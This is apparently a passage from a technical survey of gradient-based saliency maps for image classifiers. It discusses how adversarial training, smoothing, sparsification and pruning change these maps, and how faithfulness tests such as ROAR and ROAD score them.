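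Adversarial training had its clearest advantage on CIFAR-10, where it produced sparser maps and lost less accuracy than the other method. On the other two image datasets, its maps were also much sparser, but it lost slightly more accuracy. The advantage nearly disappears in logistic regression. The two methods tie on the mushroom dataset, and on the email dataset adversarial training scores 0.02 higher on sparsity but loses an extra 0.8 points of accuracy.

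This pattern fits the theory. In logistic regression the weights are the gradient, so penalizing either one penalizes both. In a deep network, a pixel affects the output along many paths, so its gradient entry can be large even if most weights are zero. Chalasani and colleagues conclude that the sparser maps of adversarially trained deep networks don't necessarily come from sparser weights.

### From weights to gradients

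For deep networks, the quantity to look at is therefore the gradient itself. If $\delta$ is small, the loss at $x + \delta$ is approximately $L(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)$. The linear argument then applies to the second term, with the gradient in place of the weights, and adversarial training becomes approximately

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1 \Big].$$

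*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) uses this approximation to explain sparse saliency maps. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so its gradient is proportional to the gradient of that probability, and if one is sparse, so is the other. The argument has two gaps. The approximation holds only for small attacks on smooth networks, and ReLU networks are not smooth. A network could also reduce the penalty by shrinking every entry of its gradient by the same factor, which would make the map no sparser.

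Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, close part of the first gap with a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks that separate two classes. Their training objective has three parts: the ordinary loss, $\varepsilon$ times a term for how far an attacker could move the network's output per unit of $\varepsilon$, and a weight decay penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights. They let the number of examples and the number of neurons grow without limit while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero, with the ratio $\lambda/\varepsilon$ approaching a positive constant $\alpha$. The limit $\varepsilon$ must not shrink too fast. With as many neurons as examples, $\varepsilon = n^{-1/3}$ is slow enough. The best networks then have a subsequence that converges to a classifier $f$ with the lowest possible loss on the whole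 population. Among all classifiers with that loss, $f$ minimises

$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

The first term is the average L1 norm of the gradient over the data distribution $\mu$. The second term, the Barron semi-norm, is roughly the smallest weight decay penalty of any infinitely wide network that represents $f$.

Adversarial training selects among equally accurate classifiers. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with a two-feature example containing a central square where both labels are equally likely, so any decision boundary there is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a boundary that zigzagged between individual training points. Training against L-infinity attacks produced a boundary with long stretches parallel to the axes, where the output depends on only one feature at a time. Training against L2 attacks produced a roughly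 diagonal boundary, where the output depends on both features.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The data must have positive density everywhere in the region considered, but photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The theorem applies to networks that minimise or very nearly minimise the objective, and training may not find such networks. The objective matches standard adversarial training only for special losses, which don't include cross-entropy. Lunk and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and the restriction to one hidden layer, and they rely on experiments for cases the theorem doesn't cover.

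In one experiment, a two-layer network with 4,096 hidden neurons learned to tell frogs from ships. The Hoyer index of its gradients was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after standard adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem. A map that gave equal scores to some pixel values and zero to the rest would have these indices if it used about 78, 65 and 61 percent of the pixel values, so adversarial training made the gradients sparser, but they were still not sparse.

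They also tested much deeper networks, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. In both, training with a larger attack limit gave gradients a smaller L1 norm and a higher Hoyer index. Even small limits, which hardly affected accuracy, had a visible effect. The Hoyer index matters more than their other measure, the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold, because that share also rises when all entries shrink. Most entries were extremely close to zero, though very few were exactly zero.

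Two control experiments on CIFAR-10 are the best evidence that the shape of the attack is what makes the gradients sparse. Increasing the weight decay barely changed the Hoyer index. Training against L2 attacks made the network more robust and changed the L1 norm of its gradients. But the Hoyer index stayed about the same, falling slightly as the attacks grew, so robustness alone doesn't make gradients sparse.

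### Choosing the attack to shape the map

Gong and colleagues turn the relation around. They first decide what penalty they want on the gradient and then calculate which attack will produce it. Instead of a hard limit, the attacker pays a cost $h(\delta)$ for the change $\delta$. With the same approximation as before, the attacker's best result adds

$$h^*(z) = \max_\delta \big\{ \delta^\top z - h(\delta) \big\}, \qquad z = \nabla_x L,$$

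to the loss. The function $h^*$ is called the Fenchel conjugate of $h$. For convex functions like these, taking the conjugate twice returns the original function, so the same formula leads from the wanted penalty back to the attacker's cost.

| Attacker's cost | Resulting penalty on the gradient |
|---|---|
| Free up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel, forbidden beyond | $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm |
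| Free up to an L2 length of $\varepsilon$ per patch, forbidden beyond | $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the patches' L2 lengths |
| Free up to $\varepsilon_1$ per pixel, then $(\lvert\delta_i\rvert - \varepsilon_1)^2 / 4\varepsilon_2$ | Elastic net: $\varepsilon_1$ times L1 plus $\varepsilon_2$ times squared L2 |

The second row gives a group penalty, which acts like L1 between patches and like L2 within them. It tends to switch whole patches on or off, so the map should show connected regions instead of scattered dots. The third row follows from the attacker's best change, which is $\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_2 z_i$ for a positive gradient entry $z_i$. Inserting this change gives $\varepsilon_1 z_i + \varepsilon_2 z_i^2$.

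Gong and colleagues trained networks on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet. Besides the Gini index, they report a score called DiffROAR. To compute it, they remove the pixels that the maps rank highest, train a new network on what remains, and do the same with the lowest-ranked pixels. The score is the difference in accuracy between the two networks, in percentage points, so a high score means the maps pick out pixels that matter for the task.

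| Training | Gini | DiffROAR | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 1.81 | 89.0 |
| L1, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 0.57 | 2.95 | 90.5 |
| L1, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ | 0.66 | 1.97 | 78.9 |
| Group, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ | 0.50 | 2.57 | 86.8 |
| Group, $\varepsilon = 1.00$ | 0.53 | 0.40 | 83.8 |
| Elastic net, $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$, $\varepsilon_2 = 0.05$ | 0.57 | 3.24 | 87.7 |

A weak L1 attack made the maps clearly sparser without reducing accuracy. A strong one made them sparser still, but it lowered accuracy by ten points and removed most of the gain in DiffROAR. With the strongest group attack, DiffROAR fell well below its value for ordinary training, so the sparsest map was not the most informative one.

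Adding the gradient penalty to the loss, without any attack, did not produce structured maps. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the penalty being hard to optimise. Training with random noise also worked less well than training with attacks. Both comparisons are based on looking at example maps.

### Sparser maps that are less stable

Sparsity is only one of the properties people want from a map. Bhusal and colleagues also measured whether maps stay the same when the network's output does. For an input $x$ with map $\phi(x)$ and class scores $z(x)$, relative output stability is

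$$\max_{x'} \frac{\big\lVert \big(\phi(x) - \phi(x')\big) / \phi(x) \big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert,\, c\big)},$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a high value is bad, since it means that the map changes a lot while the scores change little. The table compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing step. The maps are simple gradients, averaged over 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly.

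| Data | Training | Accuracy, % | Gini | Relative output stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | With smoothing | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | With smoothing | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 |
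| | Adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | With smoothing | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and less stable on all three datasets, and integrated gradients showed the same pattern. But part of the instability may come from how it was measured. The measure divides each change in the map by the original value at that pixel, and adversarial training brings many of those values close to zero, so even a tiny change can count as a large one. It also divides by the change in the class scores, which should be smaller in a robust network. When Bhusal and colleagues instead added random noise to the images and compared the maps by their visual structure, the adversarially trained networks were more stable.

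The loss of accuracy differs greatly between experiments. On ImageNette, the network lost 25.5 points of accuracy while its Gini index rose by 0.02. Training against the weakest L1 attack of Gong and colleagues raised the index by 0.10 on the same dataset with no loss of accuracy. They used a different network and training recipe, so a large loss for little added sparsity in one setup doesn't rule out a better result in another. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 10.4 points, compared with 0.57 for Chalasani and colleagues, who probably used a much weaker attack. Their limit of 1.0 on changes in brightness makes sense only on a scale from 0 to 255, whereas Bhusal and colleagues allowed changes of a tenth of the full range.

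The smoothing step follows from a calculation for a one-layer network with output $H(w^\top x)$. Its gradient can change between $x$ and $x'$ by at most

$$\sup_s |H''(s)| \cdot \lVert w \rVert^2 \cdot \lVert x' - x \rVert,$$

so maps are stable when the output has little curvature. To reduce abrupt changes inside a deep network, Bhusal and colleagues insert a block after its first stage, where the network represents the image as a stack of grids $A$, called feature maps. The block blurs each grid with a small Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$, mixes the blurred grids with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

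$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1 \times 1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big).$$

The block is active both during and after training. On Fashion-MNIST it reversed about two thirds of the loss in stability, and on ImageNette nearly 80 percent, although accuracy on ImageNette fell by another 4.2 points. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference. Placing the block later in the network helped stability less. Replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter produced the most stable simple gradients on Fashion-MNIST, at 10.01, but the least stable integrated gradients, at 11.94.

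Bhusal and colleagues then showed the maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student saw simple gradient maps from each of the three networks for 20 images, ten from Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. The 60 maps came in random order without the name of the network. Students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end, they saw the three networks' maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

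| Training | Sufficient | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| With smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Students often called the ordinary maps too noisy and the adversarial ones sharper but incomplete. Most of the improvement came from adversarial training, while smoothing added 0.34 to sufficiency but only 0.06 to trust. Even the best ratings were barely above the middle of the scale. There is also some reason to doubt the trust ratings, because on both datasets the two networks whose maps students trusted more made about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images as the ordinary network.

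### A sparse map of a different network

Gong and colleagues argue that their method makes gradient maps sparser without reducing fidelity, unlike smoothing or thresholding a finished map, because it doesn't change how the map is defined. The result is the exact gradient of the retrained network, so it describes that network rather than the original one, which someone may have wanted to understand.

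The old and new networks can differ considerably. The drop of 10.4 points on CIFAR-10 means that they give different labels to at least 10.4 percent of the test images. Even where they agree, they may rely on different features, since adversarial training suppresses weak features that ordinary training would use. If the wolf classifier had relied on a faint texture in the snow, a robust replacement might ignore that texture, and its map would then not show the original network's fault.

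The usual tests of faithfulness can't detect this, because they compare each map only with its own network. Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD, a test that gradually removes the highest-ranked pixels and records how far the output falls. For simple gradients on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the score from 0.20 to 0.23, so the new map describes the new network about as well as the old map described the old one, or slightly better.

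Training that targets the map itself creates a further problem. Gong and colleagues trained a bird classifier with a penalty on gradients outside the areas experts had looked at. The overlap between the top 5 percent of pixels in the map and in the experts' gaze rose from 33 to 51 percent, and accuracy fell from 67.6 to 65.0 percent. After such training, the overlap is no longer independent evidence that the network uses the same parts of the bird as the experts. The network might still use the background, because gradients can be small where the score has levelled off.

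Retraining is reasonable when the retrained network will make the decisions. A hospital that has not yet deployed a classifier can train several with different attack limits, compare their accuracy and maps, and use the one it prefers. The maps then describe the network used on patients. But if a bank's existing network has already refused an applicant, the applicant needs an explanation of that network, even if its map is cluttered.

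## What is lost when a gradient map is simplified?

The input gradient of an ordinary network usually produces a grainy saliency map, in which some bright pixels fall on the object but many others are scattered across the image with no visible pattern. Adversarial training can make the gradient sparser, but someone explaining an existing network can only simplify the map. Whether this harms the explanation depends on what causes the scattered pixels.

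In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give two possible explanations for the scattered pixels in a gradient map. The pixels may really be central to the decision, in which case the map is accurate even though the network's behavior is strange. Or the gradient at one exact point may be a poor measure of importance, because it changes sharply between images that look identical. To test the second explanation, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with faint random noise and recorded one pixel's gradient along the way. The two images looked the same to a person and the network classified every step correctly, yet the gradient fluctuated strongly.

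The fine detail in a gradient map can be both noise and a real part of what the network computes. For example, if a score depends on one pixel as $f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$, it rises steadily with a tiny ripple. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but the slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11, so the gradient at most points mainly reflects the ripple. The ripple is noise to someone who wants the overall trend, but the network does compute it, and an attack on a photograph with about 150,000 input values could exploit that many ripples at once.

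### SmoothGrad and its sparsified version

SmoothGrad averages the ripple away in three steps:

1. Make $n$ copies of the image and add independent random noise $\epsilon_j$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score at every copy.
3. Average the gradients:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_c(x + \epsilon_j).$$

In the ripple example, noise of 0.01 and enough copies bring the average slope very close to 1. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues suggest noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, because nobody knows what the correct map is. The noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range, for instance to brighter than white, and the gradients there add noise of their own. *AdaptGrad* (2024) examines this side effect.

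*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) introduced Sparsified SmoothGrad to provide a guarantee against attacks that distort a saliency map without changing the label. Before averaging the gradients of the noisy copies, the method sets the largest entries in each gradient by absolute value, for example the top 10 percent, to 1 and all others to 0. A pixel's final score is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranked in that top group.

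The guarantee is that, with high probability, at least $i$ of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels stay in the top $K$ under any perturbation up to a chosen L2 size. It applies if the $i$-th largest score is far enough above the $(2K - i)$-th largest. With 50 copies of a standard-size photograph, this gap would have to be at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies. Even then, a version of SmoothGrad without the sparsifying step gave almost no guarantee. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also reduces each map to its top-ranked pixels before certifying it.

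Levine and colleagues defend discarding the magnitudes by arguing that people nearly always see rescaled maps, often with the brightest values capped, so the ranking matters more. Their guarantee covers only stability, which a method could achieve by highlighting the same corner of every picture, without explaining any of the network's decisions.

### Five numbers, two of them kept

Suppose a gradient has five entries and a program keeps the two largest by absolute value. For the last row of the table, suppose also that features 2 and 3 swap ranks in 40 percent of the noisy copies.

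| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Top two set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over noisy copies | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The top-two map no longer shows that raising feature 2 lowers the score, or that feature 1 has a larger effect than feature 2. The three dropped entries made up 44 percent of the gradient's L1 norm. If the score is linear nearby, raising features 3 and 4 by one unit each adds 0.65, more than the 0.50 from raising feature 1, but the map gives both zero. A gradient of (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) would produce the same map. Simplifying the map raises the Gini index from 0.25 to 0.60, although the network is unchanged.

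Averaging over noisy copies makes the near-tie between features 2 and 3 visible again. But feature 4 ranks fourth in every copy, so it gets the same zero as feature 5, although its gradient is six times as large.

### Scrambling the network

Researchers need a test of faithfulness to find out whether such losses matter. At a minimum, a faithful map should change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps at each stage. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

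Plain gradients passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last grid of internal features instead of pixels. Guided Backprop failed. It discards negative values at every ReLU as it computes the gradient, which produces sharp outlines. These outlines hardly changed as the weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network.

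Randomizing the network's top layers almost immediately reduced the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings to about zero for integrated gradients with their signs kept. The maps stayed similar when only absolute values were used, and the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomization. In this case the signs carried much of the information about the network, and many simplified maps drop them first.

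The checks also have weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) agrees that a good map should depend on the weights, but argues that a method can fail the test for other reasons. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

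### Removing the marked pixels

Tests that remove the highest-ranked pixels, such as ROAD, are more demanding, but an image with many pixels removed looks unlike anything the network has seen. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. Accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.5 percent, so most of the drop had come from the images being unfamiliar rather than from missing information.

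The ROAR (remove and retrain) test deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains five new networks from scratch. A better map should reduce their accuracy more. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad also did no better than random, and when applied to plain or integrated gradients, it did worse than the single map it was meant to improve.

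A variant that squares each gradient before averaging did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues leave the reason open, but one possible reason is that positive and negative gradients cancel in an ordinary average, while their squares can't. In the ripple example, the average slope is 1 but the average squared slope is 51, so squaring preserves the evidence of fine detail that SmoothGrad removes.

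Hooker and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in ROAR. It measures new networks rather than the one the map describes. Also, if two pixels carry the same information, removing one may not lower accuracy even if the original network relied on it.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a further problem, which is that the shape of the holes can reveal the label. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so deletion leaves a hole on that side, and a retrained network can learn to look for the hole. Accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the pattern of removed pixels and $x'$ for the damaged image, they split the information that $x'$ carries about the class into three parts:

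$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The first term is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the holes. The third cancels the second only if the holes are hard to detect in the image. Their own test, ROAD (remove and debias), therefore fills each hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. With the leak from the holes' shape reduced, retraining hardly changed the results, so ROAD skips it. Skipping retraining saves up to 99 percent of the computation and lets ROAD test the original network.

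ROAD scores can still improve after some changes that can't make a map more faithful. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred finished maps and tested them again. The blur uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, although some improvements were small.

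The likely cause is that neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. On photographs of birds, deleting a random half of the pixels and retraining left 71 percent accuracy, but deleting one random rectangle of the same area left 28 percent. A map whose top pixels form solid patches therefore has an advantage over one whose top pixels are scattered, regardless of which pixels the network relies on. This may partly explain why squared SmoothGrad did well, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how patchy each map is alongside its score.

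ROAR and ROAD use only the ranking of the pixels, so their scores may not reflect what a sparsified map has lost. If a program sets the top tenth of a gradient to 1 and the rest to 0, a test that deletes the top tenth deletes the same pixels as before, so losing the signs and magnitudes doesn't change the score.

### Measuring the grain and the gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, avoid removing pixels. They treat a map as a mixture of waves, where low frequencies make broad patches and high frequencies make grain. If $S_e(\omega)$ is the share of the map $e$ at frequency $\omega$, its expected frequency is

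$$\mathrm{EF}(e) = \int \omega \, S_e(\omega) \, d\omega.$$

This measure is an average, so a grainier map has a higher value. It uses the pixels' ranks, so a few extreme gradients can't dominate it.

For faithfulness, they imagine a surrogate network $\tilde{f}$ whose plain gradient would be the simplified map of the original network $f$. The explanation gap is the total squared difference between the two gradients over the data:

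$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde{f}) = \int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde{f}(x) \rVert_2^2 \, dx.$$

In the ripple example, SmoothGrad's surrogate is the straight line $\tilde{f}(x) = x$, and the gap over an interval of length 1 is about 50. For most methods nobody can write the surrogate down, so Mehrpanah and colleagues replace the gap with the absolute difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the simplified map.

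They trace much of the grain to ReLU. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever the input crosses from one linear region to the next. Their theory links such sharp changes in the network to high frequencies in the map, provided that neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, as they are in images. To test it, they trained otherwise identical networks with a rounded version of ReLU,

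$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big),$$

which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of ImageNette, sharper versions produced grainier gradients on average. The table compares several methods on an ImageNette network with ReLU and one with $\beta = 0.9$. All values are multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Rounded: frequency | Rounded: gap |
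|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

On the ReLU network, the three methods that made the map smoother also had by far the largest gaps. Rounding the ReLU roughly halved the frequency of the plain gradient, to below that of any map of the original network. This is good evidence that the grain comes from the network, not from an error in the gradient. But the rounded network reached the same accuracy without most of the grain, so the task didn't require it at that level of accuracy.

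To compare networks fairly, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on ImageNette at 60 percent accuracy, which is low. With further training, the networks with smoother activations ended up less accurate than those close to ReLU. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales values inside a network, also increased grain considerably, so ReLU is not the only cause. And when they trained vision transformers, a different type of network, on ImageNette, the version with ReLU had a slightly lower frequency than the one with a smooth activation, the opposite of what their theory predicts.

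On networks already trained on ImageNet, the gap depended heavily on the type of network. For Grad-CAM, it was 0.130 on a ResNet-50 and 0.041 on a vision transformer. For SmoothGrad, it was 0.017 on the ResNet-50 and 0.001 on the transformer.

However, the measured gap is a weak test of faithfulness. Mirroring a map from left to right doesn't change its expected frequency, so the gap would be zero even if the mirrored map marked the wrong side of the picture. The plain gradient also has a gap of zero by definition, even where a score has levelled off and the gradient misses an important feature.

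Expected frequency doesn't measure sparsity. A single bright pixel on a black background is as sparse as a map can be but has many high frequencies, while a soft glow over the whole picture has few and isn't sparse. Keeping only the top pixels can therefore leave scattered dots, a sparse map that is still grainy.

### Pruning the network

Another way to get a simpler map is to remove part of the network. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette and deleted the weights closest to zero. They then reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, trained the network again, and repeated the cycle until 70 percent of the weights were gone. Accuracy changed little, from 84.2 percent for the full network to between 83.1 and 85.6 percent for the pruned ones.

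The Gini index of the maps rose to a peak at about 10 percent pruning for plain gradients and 20 percent for integrated gradients, then levelled off. The ROAD results for plain gradients were best at 20 percent pruning and stayed above the starting level after that. For integrated gradients, they barely changed up to 20 percent, improved beyond 30 percent and were best at 50 to 70 percent. Suwal and colleagues conclude that moderate pruning makes maps sparser and more faithful. That conclusion fits the plain gradients better than the integrated ones.

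The results for the heavily pruned networks are the most puzzling, because integrated gradients scored best on ROAD at the same pruning levels where background noise began to reappear in the maps. Suwal and colleagues also extracted the recurring visual patterns that the network used to recognise parachutes. In the full network, these were mostly brightly coloured canopies against the sky. From 30 percent pruning, they increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures, and at 70 percent most were mixed or irrelevant. This analysis covers one class and relies on visual judgement, but it suggests that integrated gradients can score well on ROAD even when the network has become harder to understand.

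The increase in sparsity did not carry over to traffic signs. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) pruned networks that recognise American and German signs. In their main networks, pruning after training changed the Gini index by at most 0.01, and removing whole filters before training on the American signs lowered it by more than 0.2. Most of the pruned networks still had better ROAD curves than the unpruned network on the American signs, while on the German signs the curves overlapped. ROAD scores can therefore improve without the maps becoming noticeably sparser.

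ROAD is also harder to interpret when it compares maps from different networks. If a pruned network loses accuracy faster as its top-ranked pixels are removed, its map may be better, or the network may cope less well with missing pixels. Removing random pixels from each network's input images would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Simplifying the map or changing the network

Sparsifying a map discards part of the evidence about a network without changing the network, whereas rounding the activations, pruning the weights or training adversarially gives the complete gradient of a different network. The figures of Mehrpanah and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. If someone used the plain gradient of the rounded network to explain the ReLU network, the difference in expected frequency would be 0.390 − 0.202 = 0.188, nearly twice SmoothGrad's gap. A changed network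 can therefore be a worse guide to the original than a smoothed map of the original, even when the changed network's own gap is zero.

If the network cannot be changed, a simplified map is less likely to mislead when it is shown with a record of what was removed. In the five-number example, this would mean keeping the sign of each entry and noting that the two visible features account for 56 percent of the gradient's L1 norm. Anyone checking whether the network uses a shortcut should also see the full gradient, because if the network relies on many weak background pixels, none of them may be in the top 10 percent.

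## Can an attack on a robust network explain its decision?

A saliency map, whether complete or simplified, shows where a network is sensitive but not what would have to appear there to change the output. An attack shows this because it produces a full-colour picture, but on an ordinary network that picture usually looks the same as the original. In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) proposed training a network until successful attacks on it become visible, then using those attacks as explanations, which they called adversarial explanations. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same name to a method that uses attacks to pick out the important parts of the original input.

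### One chest X-ray

Woods and colleagues based part of their case against earlier methods on 247 chest X-rays, 154 of which contain a marked lung nodule. They trained an ordinary network that found 66 percent of the nodules when it could mark five candidate spots per X-ray. They then explained one of its outputs with LIME and Grad-CAM. LIME divides a picture into patches, hides different combinations of them, and fits a linear model to the resulting scores.

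Woods and colleagues reasoned that if a map marks the regions that matter, an attack should mainly alter those regions. Grad-CAM highlighted the border of the nodule, which looks plausible, but the attack reversed the output with invisible noise whose location matched neither map. They conclude that neither method reliably shows the main factors behind the output.

The test doesn't prove that much, since it shows a single X-ray and gives no figure for the overlap. An attack and a map can also disagree when both are right. In the loan model, the refused applicant's income adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 points to the score, the debt subtracts 3, and the years at one address add 0.5. A map of these contributions would highlight income, but the smallest L2 attack changes debt the most, because debt has the largest weight. Similarly, the nodule could be the main evidence for the network's output even if changing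 other regions reverses that output more easily. The X-ray does show that changes outside the marked region can reverse the output, so a doctor shouldn't read the map as a complete list of what the network responds to.

### Raising or lowering a score at a fixed size

An ordinary attack looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. Woods and colleagues found that even in their robust networks this change was often too small to show recognisable features, so for explanations they fix the size of the change instead. They measure it by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. An RMSE of 0 means no change, and 1 means turning a black image white. The user picks a class and a size $\rho$. Starting from no change, the algorithm repeats these steps:

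1. Compute the class probabilities for the changed image, with any pixel value outside the valid range cut back to the nearest valid one.
2. If the change is no larger than $\rho$, take a step of fixed length in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class, or lowers it for a negative explanation.
3. If the change is larger than $\rho$, shrink it.

Alternately growing and shrinking the change concentrates its limited size on the pixels where it has the most effect. Each shrinking step weakens the change at every pixel, and the next growth steps restore it mainly at the pixels that still affect the score.

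One of their examples is a photograph of a sandwich, with $\rho$ = 0.075. Raising "donut" turned a wrinkle in the bun into a hole, and lowering "donut" removed the sandwich's round shape. Raising "sandwich" exposed a filling that could be peppers or tomatoes, with a hint of lettuce. Lowering it smoothed the bun and made the outline rounder. Raising "horse" made legs appear and turned a textured patch in the corner into a saddle.

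The donut pictures help explain the network's decision about this photograph, because they suggest that its round shape counts towards "donut" and the missing hole counts against it. The horse picture mostly shows what the network treats as a horse.

The scores after the change can also show that a correct answer is less secure than it looks. For a CIFAR-10 photograph that the network correctly labelled "cat", a change of the same size could raise the probability of "cat" to only 31 percent but that of "truck" to 57 percent. The "cat" version also darkened the animal's body and almost erased its face. Woods and colleagues infer from this that the network could not use a face in that position, perhaps because it was too small. This is an interpretation by eye, which they could have tested by enlarging the face and running the network again.

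### What the robustness costs

To make attacks visible, Woods and colleagues add a penalty inspired by Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some constant times the change in its input. Instead of setting that constant in advance, they push the network's slopes towards zero at the training images:

$$\frac{\psi}{d\,|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \, \sum_{i=1}^{d} \big| \big( \nabla_x f_c(x) \big)_i \big|^z.$$

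Here $C$ is a small set of classes picked at random for each image, $|C|$ is the number of classes in it, $d$ is the number of input values, and $\psi$ sets the strength of the penalty. Sampling classes avoids computing a gradient for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and one class per image worked as well as eight. Training has to differentiate the gradient itself, which is discontinuous in a ReLU network, so the method also replaces the corner of the ReLU with a short curve.

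They measure robustness by the accuracy-robustness area (ARA). On a graph of accuracy against attack size, this is the area between the network's curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier that ignores the image. If accuracy falls in a straight line from $A$ on unaltered images to the naive level $N_0$ at attack size $S$, the area is $\tfrac{1}{2} S (A - N_0)$. For their most robust CIFAR-10 network, this gives ½ × 0.07 × (0.684 − 0.1) = 0.0204, close to the measured 0.0197.

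| Data | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images, % | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
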